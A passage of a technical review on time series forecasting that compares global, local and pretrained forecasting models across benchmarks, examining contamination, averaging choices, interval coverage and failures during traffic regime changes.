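A global model can benefit from pooling only part of a collection. In *Measuring time series heterogeneity for global learning*, Sonnleitner (2025) trained LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree method, on groups of different sizes. Pooling a fairly small number of series improved accuracy by 8% to 13% over one model per series, and adding more series helped progressively less. This is expected in theory, since pooling ten similar series removes about 90% of the estimation error, and a thousand more can only remove part of the remaining 10%. The one-per-series models were also LightGBM, which needs a lot of data, so the gain over exponential smoothing could be smaller.

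Sonnleitner also tested whether groups with less variation in a feature produce better forecasts, as most clustering methods assume. Across 13 features of the series, the relation was significantly positive for some and significantly negative for others, so making a group more uniform can make its forecasts worse.

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists retail, electricity, water, gas and crop production as areas where global models have been the most accurate method. According to *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026), the leading entries in the M5 competition on Walmart sales used boosted trees, and the winner averaged several LightGBM models.

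*Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison in retail and supply chains. It covers more than 40,000 series of sales or spare-parts demand that contain zeros, from five datasets. A small global network called TiDE consistently beat four advanced local models, while larger networks needed more computation and were mostly less accurate. On 30,490 daily Walmart series with more than five years of history, PatchTST, one of the larger networks, was about as accurate as TiDE with two of the three probability distributions tested. But on 3,000 vehicle sales series of 18 months, its scaled error was 0.28 to 0.48 higher. The researchers ran the networks with default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the difference.

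They also found that the length of the context window hardly mattered, as long as it was not very short. Montero-Manso and Hyndman had noticed something similar on car parts and weekly grocery profits, the main exceptions to their rule that longer windows help, but had no good explanation for it. For products that sell only now and then, a longer window may therefore be a poor way to help a global model tell series apart.

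Local models did better than global ones in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026), which forecast the daily consumption of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, from 48 weekly starting points. Each home had about four years of data before the test, enough for local estimation to work well. Over the first seven days, exponential smoothing and ARIMA both had a MASE of 0.683, while the global models trained on the same homes ranged from 0.688 for boosted trees to 0.722 for the weakest network. The networks also had a disadvantage unrelated to pooling, because Neupane trained them once, before the test year, but refitted the local models and the trees every 28 days.

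One day ahead, exponential smoothing had a slightly lower error than the trees, but over 30 days the trees were about 2% better. A likely reason is, again, that the trees had more information. They received the day of the year and the consumption 364 days earlier, while the local models had only a weekly cycle. Consumption in Erbil is 27% above average in January and 22% below it in July. Details from a household survey, such as the number of rooms and occupants, made practically no difference to the trees, perhaps because past consumption already reflects them.

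*Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) reports the opposite result for electricity load in larger areas. Global models were more accurate on average, and local models did worst where load was volatile. The two studies differ in forecast horizon, length of history and level of aggregation, among other things, so comparing them does not show which difference explains the disagreement.

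### Averages and individual series

Most of these results are averages over a collection, so they don't show how many series a global model forecast worse than a local one. Pesaran and colleagues counted such series in two collections. The first contains quarterly changes in real house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, with 128 forecasts for each between 1991 and 2023. Their linear model predicts each area's change from its own last value and the averages of its neighbours, its region and the country. The second contains monthly inflation in 187 categories of the American consumer price index, with up to 599 forecasts each. For both collections, they re-estimated the models before each forecast from the latest 60 observations.

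The table compares four of their eight methods, including empirical Bayes and the combination of individual and pooled forecasts. The average error is the MSE relative to the individual models' MSE, and "best" and "worst" refer to all eight methods.

| | Average error | Beat the individual model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **House prices** | | | | |
| Individual | 1.00 | – | 1% | 57% |
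| Pooled | 0.92 | 61% | 12% | 16% |
| Combination | 0.92 | 94% | 16% | 0% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 19% | 0.3% |
| **Inflation** | | | | |
| Individual | 1.00 | – | 0.5% | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.88 | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| Combination | 0.93 | 73% | 13% | 0% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 39% | 0% |

On inflation, the pooled model had the lowest average error of all eight methods, 12% below that of the individual models. But it was less accurate than the individual model for 56% of the categories and the worst of all methods for 40%. When each category was tested separately, the pooled forecasts were significantly better for 35 and significantly worse for 60.

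The average squared error can fall while the forecasts for most series get worse, because a few volatile series contribute most of the total. Suppose nine products have an MSE of 1 and a tenth has an MSE of 20. A pooled model that raises the nine to 1.1 and lowers the tenth to 16 reduces the average error by 11%, although nine of the ten forecasts are worse. Scaled measures such as MASE reduce this problem but do not remove it, because large gains on some series can still outweigh small losses on many others.

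The pooled model's errors, relative to those of the individual models, also varied widely across series, with a long tail of series that it forecast very badly. Pesaran and colleagues attribute this risk to series whose coefficients lie far from the average. A retailer that looks only at the average error could switch to a global model and not notice that some products now run out every week.

Pooling also helped only at certain times. When the individual model predicted a change in house prices close to the area's average, the pooled model's MSE was 16% higher than the individual model's, and empirical Bayes's was 4.5% lower. The pooled model's overall advantage on house prices must come from quarters when the individual model's prediction was further from that average.

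In both collections, the individual models gave the worst forecasts for more series than any other method did, so fitting a separate model to each series does not protect against bad forecasts. Empirical Bayes came closest to providing that protection. Across both collections, it was significantly more accurate than the individual model for 343 of the 549 series and significantly less accurate for only two.

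## Benchmarks of pretrained forecasters across domains

A global model trained on one retailer's products only has to handle the differences between those products, while a pretrained forecaster also has to handle river levels, server loads and hospital admissions with parameters fixed in advance. Researchers measure how well this works with benchmarks, which are public collections of forecasting tasks from many domains with one scoring rule. The three that matter most for current models are GIFT-Eval (2024), fev-bench (2025) and TIME (2026).

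### How the benchmarks work

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 97 settings | 100 tasks | 98 tasks |
| Data | 55 datasets, mostly forecast one series at a time | 68 tasks with several related series or extra inputs such as holidays | 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks rarely or never contained |
| Accuracy of single values | MASE | MASE | MASE |
| Accuracy of ranges | CRPS | scaled quantile loss | CRPS |

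In GIFT-Eval and TIME, a setting or task is one dataset at one horizon, so a dataset with a short and a long horizon counts twice. For each setting, the evaluator averages the model's MASE over all series and test windows and divides the result by the seasonal naive forecast's average. The final score is the geometric mean of these ratios. A model that halves the naive error in one setting and doubles it in another therefore scores 1, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.25. The same procedure applies to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the absolute error to forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes.

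GIFT-Eval also ranks the models in each setting and averages the ranks. The main summaries on fev-bench are the skill score, which uses the same kind of mean, and the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons on single tasks that a model wins. All three benchmarks give a setting with ten series the same weight as one with ten thousand.

TIME (Qiao, Pan et al., 2026) contains data from government portals, companies, open repositories and competitions. A program flags gaps, outliers, nearly constant series and series that a statistical test can't distinguish from pure noise, and human reviewers decide what to remove. The reviewers also choose horizons to suit each dataset's use, with advice from a language model, while GIFT-Eval derives horizons from the sampling frequency. Removing the noise-like series makes differences between models easier to see, but it also excludes series on which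 no method can beat a naive forecast, and a real collection may contain many of those.

All three benchmarks have ties to companies that develop competing models. The lead author of GIFT-Eval also worked on Salesforce's Moirai 2.0, the team behind fev-bench overlaps with Amazon's Chronos-2 team, and two of TIME's authors work for Datadog, which develops Toto.

### The case for a single model

The October 2026 paper on Chronos-2 contains the strongest evidence for using one model everywhere. Without training Chronos-2 on the tasks in fev-bench, Ansari and colleagues compared it with statistical methods, with boosted trees and networks trained separately for each task, and with other pretrained forecasters. Its skill score was 11.8 percentage points higher than that of CatBoost, the best task-specific model for single-value forecasts, and 5.2 points higher than that of TimesFM-2.5, the best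 of the other pretrained models. It also had the highest win rate, 9 points above that of TiRex.

A model with a good average score can still fail badly on individual tasks. Ansari and colleagues therefore also report improvability, the percentage by which switching to the best tested model for each task would reduce a model's error. If Chronos-2 has a MASE of 0.80 on a task and the best model has 0.76, its improvability is 5%. Average improvability was 4.5% for Chronos-2 and 10.5% for TimesFM-2.5, the next best. Using Chronos-2 for every task is therefore only slightly less accurate on average than picking the best model for each task in advance, which nobody can do reliably.

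The 4.5% measures the distance to the best tested model, so it is not an estimate of the specialisation gap. A forecaster that knew the rule of each series could be better than all the tested models. But choosing the best model after seeing the results rewards luck, which inflates the figure. Each task's error is also an average over its series, so a task with low improvability can still contain many series that another model would forecast better.

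Much of Chronos-2's lead comes from its ability to use related series and extra inputs such as promotions. Without this ability, its skill score was 4.1 points lower and its win rate 10.7 points lower. When it forecasts each series alone, it leads TimesFM-2.5 by only about one point of skill and probably falls slightly behind TiRex on win rate. This fits the theory, in which only more information lowers the best attainable error.

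### Standings in 2026

The models compared with Chronos-2 in that paper date from 2025 or earlier, and the rankings change with every release. Qiao and colleagues used the TIME benchmark to test 12 models released up to October 2025. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex had the lowest errors, and newer versions consistently outperformed their predecessors.

The leading models from the generation of Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1 are nearly tied on GIFT-Eval. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer on public and synthetic data. Its MASE and CRPS were statistically indistinguishable from those of these three models.

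*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) compares the newest models on windows from GIFT-Eval and a 20-task part of fev-bench. In each window, the researchers strengthened one structural feature, such as the trend, the seasonal pattern or the influence of another series. This "capability-focused evaluation" gives a score for each of eight features instead of one overall score. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate model on at least five of the eight features in every group of tests. On the altered windows from the short-horizon part of GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 both had a MASE of 1.29, compared with 1.31 for Chronos-2, 1.33 for TiRex-2 and 1.40 for TimesFM-2.5. Because the windows were altered, these are not official leaderboard scores.

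Zhang and colleagues also measured whether a forecast changes by the right amount when the series changes. When they made a linear trend steeper, a straight-line extrapolation followed the change better than any pretrained model. This test favours straight lines by construction, but it shows that a pretrained model can have a low average error and still respond too weakly to a growing trend. A retailer relying on such a model would order too little of a product whose sales are rising quickly.

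### Test data newer than the models

Nearly all benchmark data were public before developers trained the models, so a good score may partly reflect memorised data. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (September 2026) tried to rule this out by starting every forecast on 1 January 2026. They compared four classical methods, three models trained on each dataset and six pretrained models. The data came from five domains and formed seven groups, because Wikipedia pageviews were included at three frequencies. The table shows the average MASE of seven of the thirteen forecasters.

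| Group (number of series) | Seasonal naive | Theta | AutoARIMA | N-BEATS | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pageviews, daily (500) | 1.080 | 0.961 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.734 | 0.695 | **0.689** |
| Pageviews, weekly (500) | 1.642 | 1.499 | 1.505 | 1.326 | 1.106 | 1.089 | **1.073** |
| Pageviews, monthly (500) | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.853 | 0.819 | **0.620** | 0.621 | 0.623 |
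| Weather, hourly (300) | 1.359 | 1.280 | 1.191 | 1.093 | **1.043** | 1.073 | 1.069 |
| Air quality, hourly (379) | 1.142 | 1.120 | 1.024 | 0.903 | **0.895** | 0.903 | 0.901 |
| Danish electricity, hourly (46) | 1.443 | **1.045** | 1.183 | 1.227 | 1.155 | 1.201 | 1.157 |
| Exchange rates, daily (29) | 2.405 | 2.448 | 2.502 | 2.539 | **2.390** | 2.400 | 2.418 |

Theta is a classical method that combines a trend line with exponential smoothing, and N-BEATS is a neural network that Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained on each group. The pretrained models did best on five of the seven groups. Theta came first on electricity, but its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. On exchange rates, there were no statistically significant differences among the thirteen methods, including the seasonal naive forecast.

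Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model was public before the forecasts began, but Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, after nearly all the test windows had ended. Its training data could therefore include the test period. This doesn't change the main result, because TimesFM-2.5 from September 2025 was almost as accurate, and its error on daily pageviews was still 25% below AutoARIMA's.

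The single starting date is a bigger problem because the hourly forecasts cover 48 hours, so the results for weather, air quality and electricity depend on 1 and 2 January alone. New Year's Day is a public holiday with unusual electricity use, so this one window is weak evidence that Theta is the better method for Danish electricity.

### Close to the best, but rarely first

Chronos-2 and TimesFM do well on average, but no model is the best on most individual series. Among thirteen forecasters, a model that came first on every series would have an average rank of 1, and one that performed at chance level would average 7. The best average rank in each of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's seven groups was between 4.6 and 5.9. Chronos-2 led on the weather series with an average rank of 5.5.

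This is compatible with low improvability because ranks don't measure the size of the differences. On the weather series, the average MASE of the six pretrained models lies between 1.043 and 1.073, so a model can fall from first to sixth place with an error only 3% higher. The gap to older methods is larger, with AutoARIMA's error 14% higher than Chronos-2's and Theta's 23% higher.

Applying the improvability measure to the group averages of all thirteen forecasters gives 2.7% for Chronos-2, 2.1% for TimesFM-3 and 16% for Theta. Theta is the best model for one group, but using it everywhere would give much less accurate forecasts on the other domains. A pretrained forecaster is the safer choice for a user who must choose one model without testing, though it will seldom be the best model for a given series. Improvability calculated on group averages does not measure the gains from choosing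 a model for each series, which could be larger.

Rankings also change with the kind of series and the forecast horizon. On TIME, Chronos-2 led on stationary series and TimesFM-2.5 on non-stationary ones, whose statistical properties change over time. Toto ranked sixth on stationary series and third on non-stationary ones. Zhang and colleagues found that Toto 2.0's average rank on GIFT-Eval worsened from 2.1 at short horizons to 5.4 at long ones.

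Knowing that a series has a strong trend or several seasonal cycles is so far only slightly useful for choosing a pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues held out groups of datasets, recommended three models based on the rest, and checked whether the best model on the held-out series was among them. Recommendations based on overall accuracy succeeded in 138 of 211 cases (65.4%), and those based on how well the models responded to the relevant feature succeeded in 145 (68.7%). A difference of seven cases could easily be due to chance.

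### Familiar domains

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither the strength of a series' seasonal pattern nor its irregularity, measured by spectral entropy, explained why the advantage of pretrained models varied, though they had expected such properties to explain it. Pageviews had almost no measured seasonality but showed the largest gains, up to 28% over the best classical method. The weather series were the most seasonal, and the gain there was 12.5%. Exchange rates were as irregular as daily pageviews, but pretrained models had no advantage on them.

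Seven groups are too few for any such comparison to be conclusive. The seasonality measure also cannot detect yearly patterns in weekly pageviews, such as interest in an article that returns every summer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi set the season length for these series to one week, which makes the measured seasonality zero by definition.

The domains in the training data fit the pattern better. According to TimesFM's developers, Wikipedia pageviews up to late 2023 make up most of its training data. The test data were newer but came from the same source at the same frequencies. To separate the effect of familiarity from the difficulty of the series, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared pretrained models on identical series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on pageviews, but only 0.09 places ahead on the other four domains. Testing on newer data therefore rules out memorised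 values but not experience with the domain.

They describe the effect as modest and as an association, not a proven mechanism. The table supports this caution. On daily pageviews, Chronos-2's error is 21% below AutoARIMA's, and TimesFM-2.5's is 5% below Chronos-2's. TimesFM's training on pageviews can therefore explain only a small part of the pretrained models' advantage, although the Chronos models may have been trained on pageviews too. Such training also cannot easily explain why all six pretrained models beat the classical methods on weather and air quality.

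Wen and colleagues tested the effect of overlapping data more directly by training the same network on two collections, one of which shared datasets with 23 of the 97 GIFT-Eval settings. The network trained on the overlapping collection had the best MASE and CRPS of all the models they compared. However, it also received 10 million mixed series, while the other received 4 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap.

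### Small datasets and unseen regions

A user's data may be unlike anything in the training collections. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested TimesFM, TiRex and TimeGPT on four synthetic datasets and on two years of daily electricity use from one home. Two of the synthetic datasets combine sine waves whose periods fit together, so the pattern repeats cleanly. The other two combine waves with unrelated periods, and the model sees only part of the overall cycle.

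TiRex had a mean absolute error of 0.11 over 128 steps on one of the simple datasets and 1.1 on one of the irregular ones. Over 512 steps, the errors were 0.37 and 3.3. Karaouli and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how closely the data resemble the training data. The results fit this view, but there is another explanation. If the window covers only part of a cycle, several continuations are plausible, and any model would be less accurate. The experiment included no estimate of the lowest attainable error, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

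For the home, SAMFormer, a network with only 49,500 parameters trained from scratch, had an error of 4.28 with 128 days of context and a horizon of 128 days. TimesFM, with 500 million parameters and further training on the same data, had an error of 4.49. A small specialised model can therefore beat a large pretrained one, but pretraining may still be useful for such data. In the same study, TiRex had an error of 3.78 for the same window and horizon without any training on the home's data, which is 12% lower than SAMFormer's if both comparisons used the same test days. The test is also very small, because two years of data from one household contain only five separate stretches of 128 days, including those used for training.

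*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested how well networks transfer to regions outside their training data, using about twenty years of weekly data on influenza-like illness in ten regions of the United States. In one test, the networks forecast later weeks in the regions they were trained on, and in the other, they forecast regions withheld from training. The table shows the MSE of the one-week-ahead forecasts.

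| Model | Later weeks, same regions | Unseen regions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.127 | 0.166 | 31% |
| TFT | 0.143 | 0.191 | 34% |
| LSTM | 0.122 | 0.197 | 61% |
| iTransformer | 0.132 | 0.256 | 94% |
| TiDE | 0.154 | 0.392 | 155% |
| Chronos-T5-base, no influenza training | 0.151 | 0.218 | 44% |

Chronos-T5-base, an early member of the Chronos family, serves as a control because it was not trained on any of the regions. Its error rose by 44% from the first test to the second, so the second test set was probably harder to forecast. PatchTST lost no accuracy relative to Chronos when moved to new regions: its error was 16% below that of Chronos in the first test and 24% below it in the second. TiDE's error went from about the same as that of Chronos to 80% above it. How well a global model transfers to new series therefore depends strongly on the network, even when the series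 describe the same disease in the same country.

In the same study, PatchTST's average MSE over horizons of one to four weeks was 0.439 when it had trained only on influenza-like illness. Pretraining on influenza hospitalisations reduced this to 0.412, and pretraining on hourly road traffic in California, which has no causal link to influenza, reduced it to 0.422. Pretraining on weekly COVID-19 deaths also helped PatchTST but raised iTransformer's error from 0.471 to 0.490, a small case of negative transfer. Similarity of subject matter is therefore an unreliable guide to which data will help.

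### One architecture for every domain

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that no single network design can be both general and the best in each domain. One reason they give is that weather forecasters use terrain and pressure maps, while traders use news and order books, and one network can't accept all of these. A general model that reads only numbers leaves out information that specialists use.

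Ma and colleagues also argue that the error in learning a process shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the time span of the observations, so more sensors or finer sampling over the same period add little. In one common benchmark, traffic and electricity each have nearly 200,000 time steps, but four of the ten domains, including stocks and health, have at most 2,500. They conclude that only knowledge built into the model, such as the physical laws of a power grid, can make up for the shortage of data.

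As evidence, they note that winners of forecasting competitions combined hand-made input features with boosted trees and plain neural networks, and that none of nine recent papers on finance, weather, health and traffic used the general designs from time-series research. They also cite a study in which almost any of eight networks could rank first if the experimental settings were chosen to suit it. They therefore recommend specialised models, or systems that learn to choose a suitable model for each dataset.

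Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2, a pretrained model, with a group of specialised networks at forecasting river flow in 1,582 German catchments. They scored the models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for always predicting the average flow. The median score was 0.68 for Chronos-2 and 0.90 for the specialised networks, which had trained on all the catchments and also received facts such as soil texture and elevation. Going by these medians, Chronos-2's squared error was about three times as high. Chronos-2 had rainfall and temperature records as inputs, and without them its score was 0.15. Further training on the river data closed the gap with the specialised networks.

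The argument about scarcity is weaker. Having only ten years of data limits a specialised model as much as a general one, and pooling helps when histories are short. Ma and colleagues reply that data from domains with contradictory rules may do harm. That is possible, but it depends on whether the heterogeneity between domains exceeds the estimation error, which the $1/\sqrt{T}$ bound does not settle. The three competitions they list are also all financial, and even the best methods struggle to beat a naive forecast in finance.

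Most of their evidence also concerns network designs that researchers train anew on each dataset, rather than one set of pretrained parameters. Wen and colleagues partly support them on design, since a standard transformer matched more elaborate ones. Wen and colleagues also found that a richer mix of training data improved accuracy more than a larger network did. Letting the network use 8,192 past values instead of 2,048 lowered its MASE, relative to the seasonal naive forecast, from 0.721 to 0.696. Both results suggest that progress now comes less from new designs than from more data and more context.

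Transport forecasting provides the clearest counter-evidence, because researchers there have developed many specialised networks that use road maps to link neighbouring sensors. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) tested Chronos-2 on ten datasets of traffic, shared bicycles and electric-vehicle charging, giving it one week of past data and no training on those datasets. It had the best average rank on nine of them. For traffic speeds in California 45 minutes ahead, its mean absolute error was 2.90, against 3.57 for the best specialised network. For shared bicycles in New York, even the historical average had a lower mean absolute error than every specialised network, so some of these networks were weak baselines.

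The exception was traffic speed in Los Angeles. One hour ahead, Chronos-2 had an error of 4.72, compared with 3.60 for the specialised network DCRNN and 4.19 for the historical average. Shao and colleagues found many sensors with similar pasts but different futures in the Los Angeles data. They found the same in data from the San Francisco Bay Area, where Chronos-2 ranked first, so this kind of heterogeneity alone does not explain the failure.

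Some of Chronos-2's wins are suspiciously large. When it forecast the occupancy of charging stations, its error was 1.90 three hours ahead and 1.89 twelve hours ahead, while the error of repeating the last value doubled from 4.04 to 8.22. It is unusual for an error to be this low and not grow with the horizon. Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues moved the forecast window forward one step at a time and let Chronos-2 attend across the series in a batch. If windows with different starting times shared a batch, some contained values that others had to forecast. The paper does not describe how the batches were composed, so this is only a possibility. The data also date from 2012 to 2023, before the release of Chronos-2, and may have been part of its training data. The results for highway speeds look more ordinary because the errors grow with the horizon, so they are better evidence that a general model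 can compete with specialised ones.

### Contamination and averaging

In August 2026, Hyndman, a statistician and co-author of a standard forecasting textbook, said he doubts many of the accuracy claims made for pretrained forecasters, mainly because papers often compare these models with badly tuned statistical methods or leave out the strongest ones.

He also considers public leaderboards increasingly unreliable because of contamination, the presence of test data in the training data. He cites an audit of 401 datasets used across 22 pretrained models, which found that only 6% had never been used to train any model. Contamination can also be indirect, since a model trained on other sales series from 2020 has already learned how the pandemic affected shops, even if the test series are new to it.

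TIME reduces this risk by using less familiar data, but some of these data come from public portals that model developers can also use. Only tests on values recorded after a model's release rule out memorisation, and even those can favour a model that was trained on the same domain. Live benchmarks run such tests continuously by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist.

A single series can also distort an average score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi initially included a Danish hydropower series from an area with almost no hydropower, and its values were all zero except for one tiny one. This made the denominator of MASE close to zero, so two networks received scores in the tens and hundreds of millions. That series, one of 47, raised the two networks' average MASE for electricity by six orders of magnitude, though the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

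Less extreme choices matter too. When Qiao and colleagues weighted every series in TIME equally, rather than every task, the models' ranking changed. They consider the right level of averaging an open question. A retailer might reasonably weight each product by the cost of running out of it instead.

A forecast can also have a low average error and still be useless for its purpose. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that has a MASE of 0.66 but misses the clear spikes in the series. When a series varies a lot, pretrained models tend to predict a nearly flat line, which often scores well. If a product sells mainly during promotions, a store that relied on such a forecast would run out of stock during them.

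In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, the 80% intervals around every pretrained model's forecasts contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes on average. Moirai 2.0's intervals contained only 71%, while Theta's contained 89%. A retailer that set its safety stock from a pretrained model's intervals would run out more often than planned, even if the model's central forecasts were better than Theta's.

Only the simple statistical methods have the low computing demands that Hyndman counts in favour of statistical methods. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured a median of 0.04 seconds per series for Theta, 0.02 for Chronos-2 and 3.8 for AutoARIMA on the same hardware. Forecasting a million products on one machine would therefore take about 12 hours with Theta, 5 hours with Chronos-2 and more than six weeks with AutoARIMA.

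Hyndman's most useful recommendation is to test the candidate methods on the organisation's own data from many starting dates. A retailer's unpublished sales records, for example, are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The retailer can also count how many products each method forecasts best, instead of relying on one average.

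## Errors over time, by regime and on live data

A retailer that tests a forecaster from many starting dates usually averages all the errors into one number. This number can look good even if the forecaster fails whenever demand changes, because changes are rare. Averaging the errors separately for each period reveals these failures.

### Traffic between free flow and congestion

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, did this for traffic speeds. They tested three early pretrained forecasters, Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 1.1, without further training. The data are speeds at five-minute intervals from Los Angeles (207 sensors, 2012) and the San Francisco Bay Area (325 sensors, 2017). In each area the researchers drew three random sets of 30 sensors from the 50 with the most congestion. The models received 14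 hours of readings and forecast up to an hour ahead.

The researchers then classified each forecast period by the speeds the sensor recorded during it. A period counts as free flow if all the speeds were above 55 mph, as congestion if all were below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise.

Speeds at a congestion-prone sensor cluster near 18 and 65 mph and rarely stay between 30 and 40. While a road has spare capacity, cars drive close to the speed limit. Once demand exceeds capacity, a queue forms and speeds drop sharply. A road at 55 mph at 6:45 in the morning may be at 65 or 15 mph an hour later. If both are equally likely, any forecast between them misses by 25 mph on average, and a 90% interval has to include both.

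The table shows the results one hour ahead. The last three columns give the share of outcomes in transitions that fell inside the 90% interval, before and after two corrections.

| | Error, all periods (mph) | Error, transitions (mph) | Coverage, original | Coverage, mixture | Coverage, mixture and widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles** | | | | | |
| Historical baseline | 12.90 | 9.47 | 81.6% | – | – |
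| Chronos-T5 | 5.77 | 9.83 | 68.2% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 6.20 | 9.99 | 68.6% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| Moirai 1.1 | 5.84 | 9.72 | 80.3% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| **Bay Area** | | | | | |
| Historical baseline | 3.11 | 11.05 | 81.7% | – | – |
| Chronos-T5 | 3.07 | 11.04 | 65.0% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 | 11.11 | 54.9% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Moirai 1.1 | 3.09 | 11.33 | 71.6% | 74.2% | 74.9% |

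In the Bay Area, the mean absolute error is about 3 mph overall, 11 mph in transitions and 1.3 mph in free flow. Transitions must therefore make up roughly a sixth of the forecasts and more than half of the total error. Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals contain close to 90% of the outcomes in free flow but only 55% in transitions.

For each sensor, the historical baseline draws 100 of the speeds that followed the current speed in the training data, without using a forecasting model. If the sensor has often dropped from 55 to 15 mph, some of the draws are near 15, so the interval includes both peaks. The pretrained models centre their intervals between the peaks, at about 30 to 45 mph.

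Wang and colleagues describe the baseline as far less accurate overall, but this is true only for Los Angeles. Even there, the baseline's overall error looks suspicious. Its error in transitions is 9.47 mph, so its error in free flow or congestion must exceed 12.9 mph, even though steady traffic is the easiest to forecast. The Los Angeles data contain zeros in place of missing readings, which may have distorted the baseline's results.

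The low coverage in transitions is also partly a result of the definition, because the researchers identified transitions from the outcomes. Suppose a free-flowing road has a 4% chance of congestion within the hour. A correct interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains 90% of all outcomes but leaves out the congested speeds. Even an ideal forecaster would therefore cover less than 90% of outcomes in periods selected this way, and the researchers did not estimate how much less. Comparing forecasters on the same periods is fairer, and there the baseline's lead of up to 27 percentage points is still large.

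### Adding the missing peak

Wang and colleagues propose a correction, bimodal mixture augmentation, that combines the two methods. It replaces some of a pretrained model's 100 sample forecasts with draws from the sensor's historical speeds. The number replaced grows with the historical probability of a change of regime from the current speed, so it is almost zero in steady free flow. A single weight between 0.1 and 0.5, which the researchers chose on ten held-out windows, sets the overall strength. Once more than 5% of the samples are near 15 mph, the lower end of the 90% interval moves there too.

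The mixture raised coverage in transitions by 3 to 16 percentage points. Adaptive conformal inference, a standard method that widens the intervals after misses, raised it by only 0.5 to 3 points on its own, because a slightly wider interval around 40 mph still contains neither 15 nor 65 mph. Using both raised it by 3 to 19 points, but no model reached 90% coverage.

Coverage improved, but the intervals became about 50% to 80% wider. Any interval covers more if it is wide enough, and the researchers report no score, such as CRPS, that weighs width against coverage. They state that the mixture preserves the pretrained model's accuracy, but their tables don't include error figures for the corrected forecasts.

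### Shared model or missing history

Two problems could explain the failure in transitions. A single model used for every series may not capture the patterns of a particular sensor, or the history may not contain enough information for any model to forecast the transition.

The evidence suggests that the central forecast is limited by what the history contains. The baseline uses each sensor's own record, yet its error in transitions is almost the same as that of the pretrained models. Past speeds at one sensor are not enough to predict whether a queue is about to form, just as past readings are not enough to predict when an operator will switch a machine. Data from sensors further along the road might be, but none of the tested methods used it.

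The gap in interval coverage, however, partly resembles a specialisation gap. A sensor's tendency to drop to 18 mph is visible in months of training data but may not appear in the last 14 hours, so the baseline has information that the shared model lacks. A longer window or further training on the sensors might close the gap, but the study tested neither.

*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026), a second traffic study, separates the two explanations more clearly. It tested the newer models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on the same two datasets and on traffic volumes from 716 sensors in San Diego, comparing weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and sensors in one location with the rest. In seven of the nine comparisons, the errors stayed about the same or fell. The clearest failure over time was on weekend traffic in San Diego, where Chronos-2's error was 29% higher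 than on weekdays and TimesFM-2.5's was 8% higher, though the 8% difference could be due to chance.

The table shows the mean absolute error on these weekends, in vehicles per 15 minutes. Graph WaveNet is a specialised network that uses the links between sensors.

| Forecaster | Weekend error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 26.1 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 23.8 |
| Historical average | 21.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all weekdays | 24.7 |
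| Graph WaveNet, trained on a small sample of weekdays | 29.3 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on an equally small sample with weekends | 15.4 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained only on weekends | 15.6 |

Graph WaveNet is a global model for all 716 sensors. It forecasts weekends well if its training data include some and badly if they don't, so the failure came from training without weekends. Sharing one model across sensors did not cause it, and neither did a lack of data, since the two small samples were the same size.

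The frozen pretrained models could only get such examples from the context window. Bishi and colleagues gave them 512 values at 15-minute intervals, or 128 hours. A window that ends at 8 on a Saturday morning therefore starts at midnight on Monday and contains no earlier Saturday, while one that ends on Sunday morning contains the whole of the day before. This would explain why Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2% higher on Sundays. A two-week window would test this, and Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 values, but the researchers tried only shorter windows. Errors changed by about 3% with 48 hours and rose sharply with 24 hours.

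They also adapted Chronos-2 to each window with an add-on they trained on weekdays, which raised its weekend error to 27.8. Switching models by the calendar worked better. A rule that used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends had an error of 20.5 over the whole test period, compared with 21.7 for Chronos-2 alone and 18.5 for Graph WaveNet with ordinary training.

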